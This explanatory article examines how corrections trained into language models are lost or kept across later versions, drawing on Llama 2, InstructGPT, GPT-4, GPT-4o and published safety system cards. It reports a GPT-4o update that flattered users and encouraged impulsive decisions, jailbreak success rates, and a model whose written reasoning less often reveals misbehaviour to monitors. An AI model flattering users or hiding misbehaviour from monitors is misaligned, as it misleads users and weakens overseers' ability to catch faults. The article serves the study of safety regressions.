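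Longer training could eventually erase a fault, but it would be a poor way to remove one deliberately. In this account the slow loss comes from random drift, which could also erase other things that the new data do not exercise, including earlier corrections.

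## Reports from developers and users of deployed models

Developers rarely publish what happened to a particular correction when they trained the next version of a model. Most public evidence consists of scores for whole versions, tests by outsiders, and a few accounts of updates that went wrong. It is good evidence that deployed models lose earlier abilities and habits, but it seldom identifies the cause.

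### Rhyming in Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), one of the few first-hand accounts, describes how Meta trained successive chat models, V1 to V5, on human feedback. Meta collected annotators' choices between pairs of answers in weekly batches and used them to train reward models, which score answers automatically. For most versions, the latest model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the researchers fine-tuned the next version on the selected answers.

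Meta trained successive versions of Llama 2-Chat on the answers that a reward model scored highest. Up to V3, those answers came only from the previous version, so V3 learned only from V2's answers. The models kept improving overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines of poetry. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, and "Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" reports that this solved the problem.

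Meta's researchers noticed the loss by reading the model's answers and published no figures for the loss or the recovery. Later versions also had more human feedback and better reward models, so the old answers may not fully explain the recovery. The loss was not visible in the overall scores. From V3 onwards, Llama 2 beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety, as measured by Meta's own reward models. Meta also compared each new version with the previous one on the next batch of prompts, but that would reveal a lost skill only if an annotator happened to ask for it.

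V3 may have rhymed badly because V2's winning answers contained too few good rhymes, rather than because training overwrote V2's weights. In a passage about sampling, the researchers mention that they always started each new version from the base model. If so, V3 never had V2's weights. Replaying old answers would help in either case.

### What pretraining text restored in InstructGPT

OpenAI measured a similar loss more carefully. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with SFT and then RL. People much preferred the new model's answers, but its scores on several public tests fell. The researchers then mixed ordinary pretraining text into the RL stage, using eight examples of it for every answer that the model wrote. These are the scores for the largest model, which has 175 billion weights:

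| Test | GPT-3 | After RL | After RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| The same, with solved examples in the prompt | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| The same, with solved examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| The same, with solved examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
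| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| The same, with solved examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining text more than reversed the loss on HellaSwag and recovered about 70 to 75% of the loss in translation. On DROP, it recovered 15% of the loss without solved examples and 74% with them, so much of the remaining loss probably came from failing to identify the kind of answer the test required. DROP scores answers by how closely they match a short reference, so a model that has learned to write fuller answers loses points even when it has interpreted the passage correctly.

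Ouyang and colleagues also tried strengthening a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, but on their smallest model, even 100 times the usual strength did not restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. The penalty applied only to answers to the kinds of prompt that customers send, which may be why it did not protect other abilities. When the researchers used replay but doubled the length of training for the same small model, its scores on both tests fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

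Adding the pretraining text hardly changed how people rated the answers, so a developer relying only on customer ratings would have noticed neither the loss of these abilities nor its repair. Because all of these abilities came from pretraining, the results do not show how well a correction from one round of fine-tuning survives the next.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Outsiders can compare versions of a commercial model without knowing how the developer trained them. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

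The programming result came from a change in format. The June version put marks around its code that display it neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. When the researchers removed everything except the code, GPT-4 scored 52% for March and 70% for June, so its code had improved. Any software that ran its answers directly would still have broken.

The prime-number result is harder to interpret. Both versions of GPT-4 were told to think step by step, but the June version did not. Its answers averaged 4 characters, down from 638 in the March version, and it called almost every number composite (not prime). In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed out that an early draft of the study had tested only primes. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version usually called those prime. They argued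 that neither version could really do the task and that an update had only changed which answer GPT-4 guessed.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the March version still scored 84% overall. But Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 82% of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that answers "prime" unless a number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5 would score about 91% on the expanded test. The 84% is therefore weak evidence that the March version could test for primes properly.

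A second task gives better evidence of changed behavior. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many numbers in a short range are "happy", a property that takes several steps of arithmetic to check. When the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, the June version's accuracy was 35.2%, down from 83.6% for the earlier version. Without that instruction, accuracy rose slightly between versions, from 27.0% to 32.0%. The June version had mostly stopped working through the steps when asked. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argue that slightly different prompts could still have brought out the ability.

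Some behaviour improved over the same three months. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. When the researchers added a well-known prompt for getting round refusals, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June.

The study also shows that many answers can change even when accuracy changes little. GPT-4's score on a medical exam fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of all questions went from right to wrong, depending on how many changes were from one wrong answer to another. For GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points while 27.9% of the answers changed, so as many as 14% could have gone from right to wrong. Some of these changes were due to chance. When the researchers asked the same version of GPT-3.5 a set of opinion questions twice, 3 to 7% of its answers differed.

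Such large swings may be unusual. *ChatLog* (2023), which recorded ChatGPT's answers daily and monthly, found that most scores on common benchmarks shifted by less than 5%. Its researchers chose not to investigate why the model changed, and outsiders had little information about the cause. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) was sceptical that GPT-4 had got worse, and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. But he complained that nobody could build dependable software on a model that changed every few months without release notes.

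### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began restoring the previous version three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

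None of the tests OpenAI ran before releasing the update specifically tracked sycophancy. The test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

OpenAI's update made the model more sycophantic, which shows that an update can undo a restraint that earlier training had maintained. OpenAI suspects that the new reward may have actively favoured agreeable answers, because users sometimes prefer them. This differs from forgetting that happens because training stops reinforcing a behaviour, and replaying old examples might not have been enough to counter the reward. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became.

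### Safety scores that rise and fall

The safety reports that developers publish with new models, known as system cards or model cards, sometimes state that a behaviour has got worse. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) accompanied an update to the most-used model in ChatGPT. The deployed model's scores on difficult prompts, from OpenAI, are the percentages of answers that contained nothing its policies forbid:

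| Type of request | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 65.6 | 83.2 | 92.1 |
| Self-harm | 87.4 | 92.3 | 89.5 |
| Sexual content | 93.0 | 92.6 | 86.6 |
| Violent crime | 96.2 | 96.5 | 92.6 |
| Graphic violence | 88.9 | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| Hate | 95.9 | 85.1 | 86.8 |

Self-harm scores show most clearly how an earlier improvement was partly lost: GPT-5.2 gained 4.9 points, and GPT-5.3 lost 2.8 of them (57%). OpenAI acknowledges the regressions on self-harm and sexual content, but says the declines in the two violence categories have low statistical significance.

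Training the model to refuse less could explain some of the update's losses, because it could easily weaken refusals that the model should keep. Users had complained that GPT-5.2 refused questions it could safely answer, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced a large reduction in unnecessary refusals. But OpenAI did not identify the cause of the losses, and the score for non-violent crime rose by 8.9 points in the same update.

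Google reports similar changes between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to the news article *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, the company found the newer model 4.1% worse on a test of whether written answers follow safety policies, and 9.6% worse when the prompts included images. Google (2025) calls the newer model "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series", which does not establish whether its training started from the older model's weights. If it did not, the newer model could not have forgotten corrections made to the older one.

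Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* makes the next comparison with 2.5 Flash instead of 2.0, and lists changes of −3.1% for text and −2.3% for images. These are probably improvements, since the *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card lists −3.9% for text and describes that model as safer than its predecessor. If the tests stayed the same and the changes can be added, Gemini 3 Flash was still 1.0 points worse than 2.0 Flash on text and 7.3 points worse on images. Such a lasting loss is easy to miss when each version is compared only with the one before it. Versions also follow each other quickly. On Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash are dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026.

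Outsiders can check few of these figures. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some of Anthropic's headline results depend on internal tests or settings that are not publicly available. It describes this as common practice among leading developers and calls safety regressions an industry-wide issue.

### Retesting old failures

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran regression tests to make sure that all the jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) it had found in earlier testing "remain covered", according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Such tests track individual corrections more closely than a comparison of average scores does. But OpenAI did not publish how many old jailbreaks it retested or how many had started working again. An old jailbreak can also remain covered because a separate filter blocks it,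 even if the model itself no longer refuses.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra did at least as well as Sol on all the tests of how it handles difficult harmful requests. The score for hateful content with image prompts fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a regression in monitoring, as Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI is still investigating this.

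The choice of test prompts makes lost corrections hard to see in such comparisons. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark from cases that existing models were handling badly, and it collected many of its jailbreaks by attacking earlier models. These prompts leave a new model plenty of room to improve, but they include few that the old model had learned to handle, which is where a lost correction would appear.

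OpenAI has also retired two tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model, because recent models almost always pass them. Such tests no longer help measure progress, but they would still help detect regressions. OpenAI warns that most scores from older system cards should not be compared directly with the new ones, because its policies, prompts and marking have changed.

### What a record of each correction would need

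To find out how many corrections last, a developer would have to follow each one through every later version. Here is an invented record for a correction that the developer first trains into version 2:

| Version | Weights at the start of training | Correction's examples included | Original prompts right | Reworded prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base model | No | 4% | 6% |
| 2 | Version 1 | Yes | 96% | 88% |
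| 3 | Version 2 | No | 94% | 61% |
| 4 | Base model | Yes | 95% | 90% |

Version 3 has lost much of the correction, but testing only the original prompts would not reveal this. Version 4 does well only because the developer trained it on the correction again. Published comparisons usually leave out the two columns that show this.

The record would also need results on harmless prompts that resemble the corrected ones, to catch excessive refusals. The grading rules would have to stay fixed, and the test prompts stay out of later training. The developer should also note any change to filters or the system prompt. For example, OpenAI first responded to the sycophantic update by changing the system prompt, which altered the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

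Measuring a change in how often a rare fault occurs takes many repeated answers. If a correction cuts a fault to 2% of answers and a later round of fine-tuning raises it to 6%, a test with 50 answers would find an average of one failure before the later round and three after it, a difference chance could easily produce. With 1,000 answers, the expected numbers are 20 and 60, and chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

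The reported share of corrections lost depends on which corrections the developer counts. The total should include every correction that worked at first, because counting only the faults that users report again would leave out the corrections that lasted and the losses nobody noticed. To establish the cause of a loss, the developer would need to train a second copy from the same starting weights without the suspected examples and compare the two.
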